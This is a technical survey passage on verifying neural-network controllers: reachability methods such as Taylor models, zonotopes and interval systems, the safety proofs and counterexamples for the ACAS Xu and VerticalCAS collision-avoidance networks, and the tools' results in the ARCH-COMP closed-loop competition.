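To compute where the system can go, a tool finds an approximate solution of the plant's equations and then proves a bound on its error. For example, for the equation $x' = -x$ with a starting value $x_0$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and a time step of 0.1, a simple approximation is $x_0(1 - t)$.

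1. The tool guesses that the error is within $[-0.01, 0.01]$.
2. It substitutes the approximation and this error into the equation and integrates. The result differs from $x_0(1-t)$ by $x_0 t^2/2$, which is between 0 and 0.0055, plus at most 0.001 in either direction from the guessed error.
3. The new error is therefore within $[-0.001, 0.0065]$. This interval lies inside the guess, which proves that the true solution stays within the bounds.

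If the new interval did not fit inside the guess, the tool would try a larger guess or a shorter time step.

These polynomials can become very long. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms, and the tool needs one for each state variable. POLAR-Express also passes Taylor models through the network's layers. It was the only tool to solve the 12-variable quadrotor problem, but it took almost nine minutes.

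Other tools use Taylor models only for the plant and a faster method for the network, so they have to convert between the two. JuliaReach, which Schilling and colleagues help develop, converts each Taylor model to a zonotope. It keeps the linear part exactly and replaces the rest with an interval. For example,

$$1.7 - 0.5e_1 + 0.4e_2 + 0.6e_1^2 \quad \text{becomes} \quad 2.0 - 0.5e_1 + 0.4e_2 + 0.3e_3,$$

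because $0.6e_1^2$ is between 0 and 0.6. After the zonotope has passed through the network, JuliaReach goes back to the original Taylor model for the states and attaches the new commands. The states thus keep their dependence on one another from one period to the next. But the commands get new unknowns of their own, so the link between command and state disappears. On the one-variable example, this algorithm would do no better than intervals. It nevertheless proved all the problems in the 2021 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for closed-loop tools, which no tool had managed before.

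CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, bounds the network with CROWN and the plant with Flow\*. Its developers explain in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, that it combines CROWN's linear bounds symbolically with Flow\*'s Taylor models. This keeps $u$ as a formula in $x$, which the pairing that Wang and colleagues tested did not do.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes CROWN-Reach differently, grouping it with tools that typically pass only intervals between the two parts, for example by turning a Taylor model into a box before running CROWN. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a tool can compute CROWN's bounds over a box and still substitute the Taylor model into the resulting formula. This would keep the link between command and state, but the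 bounds would be looser than necessary because the box includes states that cannot occur.

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, avoids the box. CROWN normally gives a lower and an upper bound with different slopes. DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal, so the network's output becomes one linear formula plus an interval, which is a simple Taylor model. To feed a Taylor model into CROWN, DiffReach rewrites the network as a function of the model's unknowns. It also restricts the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones. For 12 state variables, these polynomials need about 350 numbers, compared with almost 22,000 for full polynomials of degree 4.

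The fixed size also suits a GPU. In one test, DiffReach took 0.2 seconds to compute sets for a model of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can miss extreme cases, so the true ratio may be smaller.

Taylor polynomials also have a limitation, which Xie and Alanwar analysed. They are very accurate near one point, but a reachability tool needs accuracy over a whole set. For the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the Taylor series around 0 stops converging beyond a distance of $\pi$. For a sigmoid ten times as steep, that distance is about 0.31, and beyond it adding more terms makes the approximation worse. Chebyshev polynomials avoid this problem because they fit the function over the whole interval. Xie and Alanwar put them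 into polynomial zonotopes and proved closed-loop properties for which the Taylor version returned UNKNOWN.

This improvement matters most for controllers that switch sharply but smoothly between modes, and makes no difference for plants with polynomial equations. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a plant model that moves in discrete steps, and would need further error bounds to cover the continuous motion between samples.

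### Exact sets, moving intervals and an early translation

NNV's star sets can be exact for ReLU networks, but unstable ReLUs split them into more stars, and in a closed loop every resulting star enters the network again in the next period. Early tools enclosed the sets from each period in a single box or other convex shape, which brought back large errors. For nonlinear plants, NNV passes its sets to CORA (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Schilling and colleagues attribute NNV's loss of precision to this transfer. NNV ran out of memory on a model of a unicycle.

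Exact methods for linear plants face the same growth in other forms. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) reports that both the number of sets and their complexity grow exponentially. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) instead puts all the cases into a single set with one yes-or-no unknown per ReLU in each period, so the description grows only in proportion to the number of periods. But with 100 ReLUs, 50 periods would add 5,000 unknowns, and checking whether the set touches a forbidden region means searching through their combinations.

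The tool immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, turns the problem into an ordinary simulation. It replaces a system of $n$ variables with one of $2n$ variables, which are the lower and upper ends of each original variable's interval. Each lower end moves at the lowest rate of any state on that side of the box, and each upper end moves at the highest. A single run of this larger system bounds all runs of the original. In the example, the ends follow $x_{low}' = -0.5x_{low}$ and $x_{high}' = -0.5x_{high}$, so the interval shrinks as it should.

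However, this result assumes that the network updates its command continuously. So far immrax supports only this kind of feedback, and a proof about it may not apply to a controller that holds its command between updates. If the network computed $u = -3x$, continuous feedback would bring the state smoothly to 0. If each command were held for one second, the next state would be $x - 3x = -2x$, and the system would diverge. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute immrax's disagreement with the other tools on two of the competition's problems to this difference.

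The boxes can also become very loose. In Shen and Chou's comparison on a quadrotor model, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of its runs ended in sets of infinite size. The developers of immrax have since added a method that uses more general shapes with flat sides.

An earlier approach, *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018), analyzed the network and plant as a single system. It relied on the sigmoid being the solution of a simple differential equation. If $y$ starts at ½ and follows $y' = z\,y(1-y)$ for one unit of time, it ends at the sigmoid of $z$. Verisig could therefore rewrite a sigmoid network as a hybrid system, which combines differential equations with discrete jumps, and give it to an existing tool together with the plant. This kept the dependence, but every neuron added a state variable, and the method could not handle ReLU networks. Its successor, Verisig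 2.0, uses Taylor models.

### Splitting the initial set

When the computed sets are too large, a tool can split the initial set into smaller boxes and run the whole computation for each one, much as branch and bound splits a network's input region.

Schilling and colleagues had to split the set of initial states for the unicycle, which has four state variables and must reach a small target within ten seconds. Without splitting, the final set extended slightly beyond the target in one direction. They divided one variable's range into three parts and another's into eight, and left the other two whole. Analyzing the resulting 24 boxes took 93 seconds in total.

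Choosing which variables to cut matters because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables cut. Halving every range gives 16 boxes for the unicycle, 64 for the six-variable cruise-control problem and 4,096 for a 12-variable aircraft. Cutting every range into four gives almost 17 million for the aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses the dependence its sets retain to decide how to divide the initial set.

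The initial sets in these tests are also small. The unicycle starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to 0.01 radians and its speed to 0.01 units. Covering a square 10 units wide, with every heading and speeds from 0 to 5, would take about 13 billion such sets. At 93 seconds each, the laptop that Schilling and colleagues used would need some 37,000 years. Many of the sets would probably take less time, and a real project would use more computers, but neither would help much if the system had several more variables.

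Splitting also cannot make up for a method that loses dependence at every step. In the one-variable example, the interval method needs four pieces to prove that $x$ stays below 1.5 for ten steps, and 222 pieces for twenty. Schilling and colleagues saw a similar problem with Sherlock, an older tool that replaces the network with a polynomial. On a double pendulum with four state variables, Sherlock's sets diverged after seven control periods even when each range was cut into 30,000 parts.

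With a better method, the benefit of using more pieces varies by problem. On one problem, DiffReach reduced the volume of its sets by 70% with eight pieces, and the run time rose only from about 2 to 5 milliseconds. On a robot arm with 40 state variables, 512 pieces made the range of the hand's horizontal position only 13% narrower, which was still about one and a half times as wide as in simulations.

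Another way to limit the error is to compute forward over a shorter stretch. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backwards from a set of final states to find the earlier states that can lead there, so the forward and backward sets can meet partway. In experiments, FABRIC performed better than forward analysis alone, though computing backward sets through a network is also difficult.

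### What happens after the last step

All these computations stop at a chosen time, and the proof covers nothing beyond it. The cruise-control problem in the competition runs for five seconds, or 50 control periods. Suppose a car is 100 metres behind another and gaining on it at 1 metre per second, with a controller that never brakes. A five-second proof would succeed because the cars would still be 95 metres apart, but they would collide 95 seconds later.

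A tool can continue for longer, but its errors build up. Shen and Chou measured this for a quadrotor with a network controller. Over the original time span, the computed sets typically had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated ones. Over a span five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs in which the sets became infinitely large. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles, into eight pieces in all, lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of failed runs to 24%.

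A guarantee for unlimited time requires an argument that the system can never leave some safe set, because computing more steps only covers a longer finite period. In the one-variable example, every state in $[0, 1.2]$ moves to a state in $[0, 0.6]$, which lies inside the original interval, so computing one step is enough to prove that the state stays below 1.5 forever. Such a set is much harder to find for larger systems. One way to search for it is to train a certificate function alongside the controller.

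## Whether collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart

The ACAS Xu networks satisfy most of the open-loop properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for them, yet they can steer an aircraft into a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found such collisions by analysing the networks together with the motion of two aircraft. Other researchers have proved collisions impossible for similar networks, but only for a fairly narrow range of speeds, pilots and intruders.

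### From an advisory to a collision

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. To prove that this never happens, a verifier needs equations for the motion of both aircraft. It also needs a model of the pilot, because an advisory such as "climb" permits a range of accelerations and the pilot may take a few seconds to react. And it has to track the previous advisory, because that determines which network issues the next one.

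For ACAS Xu, the aircraft must be at least 500 feet apart horizontally when $\tau$, the time until the loss of vertical separation, reaches zero. In systems that tell a pilot to climb or descend, $\tau$ is the time until the loss of horizontal separation, and the aircraft must be far enough apart in height when it reaches zero.

### Proofs for two simplified systems

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for such a proof when parts of ACAS X were unfinished and unpublished, so they built two open systems modelled on early versions. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". HorizontalCAS has the same five as ACAS Xu. For each system, they computed a table of scores and trained small networks to reproduce it.

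Their method works forwards:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell and each network, use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, bound where the aircraft can be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
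4. Repeat step 3 until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set of reachable cells stops changing before it includes a collision, the aircraft stay apart indefinitely, because another second leads only to cells already in the set. The method can raise false alarms because it treats a whole cell as reachable even when only a corner of it is.

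Verifying VerticalCAS took 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time for the network queries. If the intruder flies level and the pilot accelerates exactly as expected, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when $\tau$ reaches zero. The proof still held when Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot's acceleration deviate by up to 5 feet per second squared either way, but the guaranteed gap fell to 101 feet. It failed at 6 feet per second squared. The tolerance of 5 covers every acceleration that the design model allows after a climb or descend advisory, but not the hardest manoeuvres it allows after "clear of conflict".

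With a pilot delay of three seconds, near mid-air collisions became reachable in the model. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the aircraft passes above the intruder, the system reverses its advice to a climb, but the pilot is now following the earlier advice to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule that blocks a second reversal. This rule is outside the networks, so the system they proved safe contains a small piece of symbolic logic.

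Verifying HorizontalCAS was much harder. It took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even though both speeds were fixed, at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. With exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, the proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet. The guarantee failed when the turn rates were slightly uncertain. Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks that give advisories more readily, and these tolerated an uncertainty of 0.2 degrees per second in both aircraft's turn rates.

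Two other extensions failed. When the aircraft had equal speeds, the method could not rule out a collision, and in general no controller can guarantee separation from a pursuing intruder that is at least as manoeuvrable. With position errors of up to 5%, many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the model could keep switching between them until the aircraft collided.

### Searching backwards from the collision

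*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists four studies that had applied reachability to collision-avoidance networks. According to Bak and Tran, the analyses of the ACAS Xu networks themselves covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran wanted to cover every speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Also dividing these ranges into steps of 100 feet per second would increase the HorizontalCAS grid to roughly 10 billion cells.

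They avoided most of this work in two ways. The first was to round positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before passing them to the network. All states that round to the same values then get the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The size of the network hardly matters, and there are no ReLU cases to split.

The second was to start from the collision. Bak and Tran divided the near mid-air collision zone into 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of position, speeds, heading, last advisory and type of vertical motion. For each piece, the search goes back one second at a time:

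1. Take the last advisory, say "strong left", and compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. This is possible because a turn at a constant rate is a linear operation on positions and velocities.
2. Run the networks on every grid box that overlaps this set, and keep only the boxes where a network really does advise "strong left".
3. Continue from the boxes that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this piece. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

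Such a path may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again. They proved that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original one.

Their other assumptions all favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows instructions at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Any collision must therefore be caused by the networks, whereas collisions in the noisy simulations by Julian and colleagues could have other causes.

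The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

- A slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and they still collide. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory. Low speed alone does not seem to explain the collision. Even at 100 feet per second, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 1,900 feet sideways in 30 seconds, and the fastest head-on intruder needs about 47 seconds to arrive.
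- An aircraft with an intruder behind it is already moving out of the intruder's path. The networks turn it back in.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second collides in an encounter that begins with $\tau$ at 75 seconds.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second collides with the aircraft after 159 seconds. A few seconds before, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its direction $\theta$ switches from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The two numbers mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

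The second case is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have been safer without the system. Developers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce total collisions in simulation. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions.

Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same height, and about 1,700 ended in a near mid-air collision. Nearly all of these involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, and the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a case with the aircraft flying at 882 feet per second. With $\tau$ counting down, another 150 million simulations produced only about seven near mid-air collisions.

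Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million pieces and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It covers the networks only with rounded inputs, so it would apply to an aircraft only if its software did the same rounding. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

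At the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds. The proof used at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for HorizontalCAS, even though the ACAS Xu networks are larger. However, the HorizontalCAS proof applies to the networks without rounding.

### Repairs

Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could help with certification. A rounded network behaves like a large lookup table, which a tool can check entry by entry. It would still need little memory, because the network computes each entry only when it is needed. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly. It would not remove the collisions by itself, since they also occur in the rounded system.

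Retraining can remove specific faults, but the value of a repair depends on the property it targets. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) retrains 34 ACAS Xu networks to satisfy property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues had accepted as harmless. Satisfying that property does not ensure that the aircraft stay apart. The changes to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are better examples of repair, because Julian and Kochenderfer repeated the closed-loop proof afterwards.

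### The VerticalCAS problem in the 2026 competition

VerticalCAS is also one of the 12 problems in the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on. The competition's version uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, which are smaller than the ones Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The countdown to the loss of horizontal separation starts at 25 seconds. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever of the possible accelerations the pilot chooses.

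None of the 2026 entrants checked every sequence of pilot choices. For most advisories the benchmark gives the pilot three possible accelerations, so ten steps can produce up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) allowed two shortcuts for tools that could not handle this efficiently. A tool may always use the middle acceleration, or always the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach used both shortcuts and agreed on every result, taking less than half a second per case. JuliaReach used only the middle acceleration and got the same results, and immrax did not enter this problem.

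A short calculation explains the results. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at speed $v$ and then accelerates upwards at $a$, the gap after $n$ seconds is

$$129 - vn + \tfrac{1}{2}an^2.$$

For a climb advisory, the middle acceleration is 9.39 feet per second squared and the gentlest is 8.05. The table gives the smallest gap between the aircraft at any whole second if the networks advise a climb every time.

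| Initial descent (ft/s) | Smallest gap, middle rule (ft) | Result in 2026 | Smallest gap, gentlest climb (ft) | Result in 2026, "worst" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 108.8 | verified | 106.1 | verified |
| 22.5 | 102.8 | verified | 97.7 | falsified |
| 25.5 | 94.8 | falsified | 88.7 | falsified |
| 28.5 | 85.8 | falsified | 79.4 | falsified |

The second row shows that verifying the network for a pilot who always makes the middle choice does not establish the original claim. The tools verified that case, but a pilot who climbs more gently, while still following every advisory, ends up within 100 feet. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this problem, had already reported that violation, using a tool that considers all three choices at every step.

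A violation under either rule disproves the original claim, since one permitted sequence of choices is enough. The claim is therefore false for three of the four descent rates. For 19.5 feet per second, the "worst" rule gives good evidence but no proof. The gentlest climb would always leave the smallest gap if the advisories were fixed in advance, but they depend on the state, so a pilot who climbs harder might later receive different advice. Akintunde and colleagues checked every sequence for this case over the first six steps, which took 13 minutes, and found it safe. They did not check the last four. Checking three fixed accelerations also leaves out the continuous range between them, which the forward method of Julian and Kochenderfer covers.

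The tools also differ in how they choose an advisory for a whole set of states. CROWN-Reach verifies that every state in the set gets the same advisory. The code in JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)* takes the advisory with the highest upper bound on its score, without checking that it scores highest for every state in the set. Its answers match those of CROWN-Reach here, but on another problem this shortcut could produce a false proof. In 2020, Johnson and colleagues reported that NNV found all four descent rates unsafe under both rules. NNV's result for 19.5 feet per second contradicts the results of Akintunde and colleagues and of the 2026 tools, so it was probably a false alarm.

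These results don't show whether the aircraft collide. The ten steps end with 15 seconds left on the countdown, when the aircraft are still apart horizontally, so even a verified case isn't guaranteed to stay safe after that. The violation at 22.5 feet per second doesn't imply a collision either, because it happens with 22 seconds left and the aircraft then leaves the 100-foot band again.

### A proof that covers tables and networks

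In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a different kind of proof about ACAS X, whose advisories come from tables. They described a safe region for each advisory. An encounter is in this region if the aircraft can follow the advisory from now on, with no further advisory, and never come too close to the intruder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in essentially this form, with $L$ for the safe region:

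$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\mathit{advisory};\, ?L \,\cup\, \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion})^*]\ \mathit{nocol}.$$

The brackets contain a program. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft fly on. The star means this can repeat any number of times. If the encounter starts in the safe region, the aircraft never collide.

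This covers unlimited time and continuous motion, with no grid. It makes assumptions, for example about the pilot's reaction time, and considers the encounter only from the side. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that it took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach to an intruder whose pilot makes independent decisions.

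Under the theorem, any table or network is safe if its advisories stay within the safe region, which is a control envelope like the one for the cruise-control networks. The theorem does not establish that the ACAS X table's advisories stay within it, so each table or network still has to be checked. Teuber and colleagues checked collision-avoidance networks in this way and found one that could unsafely reverse a climb into a descent.

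Julian and Kochenderfer describe the logic of the whole ACAS X family as large numeric tables. By 2019, ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, had become an international standard. The networks were only a proposal, and the ones Bak and Tran tested came from an early ACAS Xu prototype. The collisions Bak and Tran found are faults of those networks and do not show how the adopted tables would handle the same encounters.

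## What the closed-loop competition has verified

Besides VerticalCAS, the ARCH-COMP branch for neural network controllers has 11 problems, with plants such as cars, pendulums, a drone, an airplane and a spacecraft. Together they show most broadly what closed-loop tools can prove.

### The tools and the problems

Sasaki and colleagues describe ARCH-COMP as a survey of existing tools. It awards no points and names no winner. Participants choose the problems in an online forum that anyone can join, and Sasaki and colleagues warn that the choice may favour some tools. Since 2023, the organisers have run all the tools on the same type of server, with a 64-core processor and almost 1,000 GB of memory. Before that, developers used their own machines, so running times from earlier years are hard to compare.

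The competition used the same 12 problems in 2025 and 2026. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part in 2026. NNV, which had entered in previous years, did not. Some problems have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 tasks in all. The tools proved the required property in 14 tasks and found violations in seven. The other two remain open. VerticalCAS accounts for eight of the 23 tasks, including five of the violations.

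Even a large problem is easy to settle if the controller fails. The airplane problem has 12 state variables, and its network outputs six commands, the most of any problem. The controller fails within seven control periods when every variable starts at its highest allowed value. The three tools run on this problem each took less than seven seconds, and none had to bound the airplane's motion from the whole starting set.

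### Adaptive cruise control

The problem closest to driving uses the small cruise-control network introduced earlier. Each of the two cars follows the equations

$$x' = v, \qquad v' = a, \qquad a' = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2,$$

where $x$ is the car's position, $v$ its speed, $a$ its acceleration and $a_c$ the acceleration that its controller commands. The car responds to a command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term represents air drag.

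The car ahead starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The follower starts between 10 and 11 metres along, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and its set speed is 30. Neither car is accelerating. The car ahead then brakes with $a_c = -2$. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at or above

$$D_{safe} = 10 + 1.4\,v_{follower},$$

which is 52 metres at a speed of 30. This is a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision.

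All four tools proved it. immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The proof from immrax assumes continuous feedback.

The requirement is easy to meet, however. In the worst case, the cars start 79 metres apart. During the five-second test, the car ahead covers about 139 metres, and a follower whose network always commanded zero acceleration would cover about 150.5. That would leave a gap of more than 67 metres, above the required 52. Even a constant command to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared would pass. If the car ahead kept braking after the test, the follower with zero commanded acceleration would hit it between five and six seconds later. The proof therefore rules out a network that accelerates hard towards a braking car, but it does not show that the network brakes in time.

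The scenario also leaves out most of what makes following a car difficult. The car ahead brakes at about a third of the 6 metres per second squared assumed for full braking in the earlier examples. The road is straight, no third car cuts in, and the network receives exact measurements. The model puts no limit on how hard the follower can brake. Each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, and the car ahead starts faster, so the gap grows at first. The NNV experiments described earlier showed that the verdict can change with the speed of the car ahead.

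### Four harder problems

The table shows the 2026 results for the tasks that best separate the tools. immrax has no results for any of them.

| Task | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | proved only from a far smaller starting set, 10 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | proved in 67 s, 225 pieces | proved in 825 s, 72 pieces |
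| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | proved only for half the range of starting speeds, 7 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | proved only from a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |

**Quadrotor.** The drone must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds and stay there. Its three position and three velocity variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA handles this whole set at once because it keeps each command matched to the state that produced it. Even so, it cannot use straight-line approximations for every neuron and succeeds only by refining some of them, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) explain in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*.

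CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear formulas, which are tight only over small regions, so its developers cut each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one velocity range into two. The tool took almost an hour to process the resulting 1,024 pieces. It can use a GPU, which might make it faster, but the organisers do not list one among the server's hardware. Its proof is still valuable because it independently confirms CORA's answer, and Wang and colleagues had got a faulty quadrotor result from CORA.

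JuliaReach loses the link between the command and the state in every control period, which probably explains why the sets it computes become too large. It succeeded only when each of the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the original starting set would take $100^6$, or a trillion, sets of this size.

**Double pendulum.** Motors have to control two hinged rods whose angles and angular velocities all start between 1.0 and 1.3. The problem has two controllers, called "less robust" and "more robust". Despite these names, the tools proved the property of the less robust controller and found a violation for the more robust one, possibly because the requirements differ. The less robust controller has to keep all four variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The more robust one has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and it fails when all four start at 1.3.

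The plant makes the proof hard. Its equations contain products of sines and cosines and divide by an expression that depends on the angles. A polynomial can approximate them well over a small region but not over a large one, so CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach split the starting set. CORA stopped without a proof after about six seconds. More splitting might have helped, as it did for CORA on one of the navigation tasks.

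**Spacecraft docking.** A spacecraft approaches another one and has to slow down as it gets closer. With $s_x$ and $s_y$ for its relative position in metres and $v_x$ and $v_y$ for its velocity, the speed limit is

$$\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. At the nearest starting point, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. Its speed there can be 0.396 metres per second, less than 2% below the limit. A tool that overestimates the speed by 2% therefore has to return "unknown".

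The difficulty can't come only from the nonlinear formula for the limit, which Sasaki and colleagues blame because no other problem in the competition has one. CORA's computed sets blow up over the 40 seconds before the formula matters, although the simulated runs look stable and the plant's equations are linear. The error probably comes from approximating the network's smooth activation functions again in every control period.

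JuliaReach proves the property if the velocity components start between −0.14 and 0.14. The highest starting speed is then about half the limit, which leaves far more room for error. In *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022), JuliaReach's proof covered only positions between 87 and 89 and velocities between −0.01 and 0.01. The newer starting set has more than 60,000 times the volume.

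In **CartPole**, the network moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it. From the eighth to the tenth second, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero. The cart's position and the pole's angle can start as far as 0.1 from zero, so the computed set must become a hundred times narrower in those two variables.

The network issues a command every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 control periods, ten times as many as in the cruise-control problem. As in the earlier one-variable example, new approximation errors in every period keep the computed set from shrinking to a point. If the set settles at a width greater than permitted, the proof fails even though the real system comes to rest. CORA succeeded after its developers reduced each starting range to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume.

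GoTube, a statistical tool, verified the full CartPole task in 40 seconds (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). It encloses the possible runs by solving optimisation problems for each time step. Because it does not carry approximation errors from one step to the next, the large number of control periods matters much less. Its answers agreed with those of the sound tools wherever those tools produced one, but it guarantees each result with only 90% confidence, which is far too low for a safety case. The CartPole result still suggests that the controller works and that the sound tools fail because of their approximations. For docking, GoTube also needed a smaller starting set, with half the original radius.

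### Two disputed verdicts

The single pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax, again with continuous feedback, found a violation. In a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, the pendulum had not swung far enough after 0.5 seconds.

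Both answers can be right, because this controller barely meets the requirement. Until 2023 the pendulum could start at up to 1.2 radians, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported that all three tools found violations that year. The limit is now 1.175 radians, about 1.4 degrees less, and the property is true with held commands. Since such a small change in the starting angle reverses the result, a change in the controller's timing can easily reverse it too.

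The other dispute concerns attitude control, in which a network applies torques to a rotating body that must avoid a certain set of states. The same three tools proved that the body avoids them. Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in the table of immrax's results but report a proof in the accompanying text. The same contradiction appears in the 2025 report, where Manzanas Lopez and colleagues count the result as a violation in their comparison of the tools. The problem description may have caused the confusion, because it lists the states that the body must not reach and then gives the aim as showing that the specification does not hold. Until the developers clear this up, the single pendulum is the only reliable example of continuous feedback changing a verdict.

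### Progress since 2019

The first competition, in 2019, had five problems and three tools, and each tool solved fewer than two problems on average. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the tools solved 60% of all tasks in 2021, 75% in 2022 and 78.3% in 2023. These percentages seem to include violations as well as proofs, because in 2023 three tools had 20 tasks each, and they proved or disproved the property in 47 of the 60 results, which is 78.3%.

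The same calculation for 2026 gives 62 of 92, or 67%. But immrax has results for only six of the 23 tasks, and the tasks have become harder, so the lower share does not mean that the tools have become worse. In 2024 the organisers added CartPole and the navigation problem. They also relaxed the requirements for the airplane and the two pendulum problems. Before this change, every tool could settle the pendulum tasks by finding one run that violated the requirement. Two of the three pendulum requirements are now true, so a tool has to prove them for the whole starting set.

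The running times, given in seconds in the table, are easier to compare because the hardware has stayed the same since 2023. In the TORA problem, a network steadies a cart on a spring by rotating a weight.

| Task and tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CORA | 358 | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | – | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
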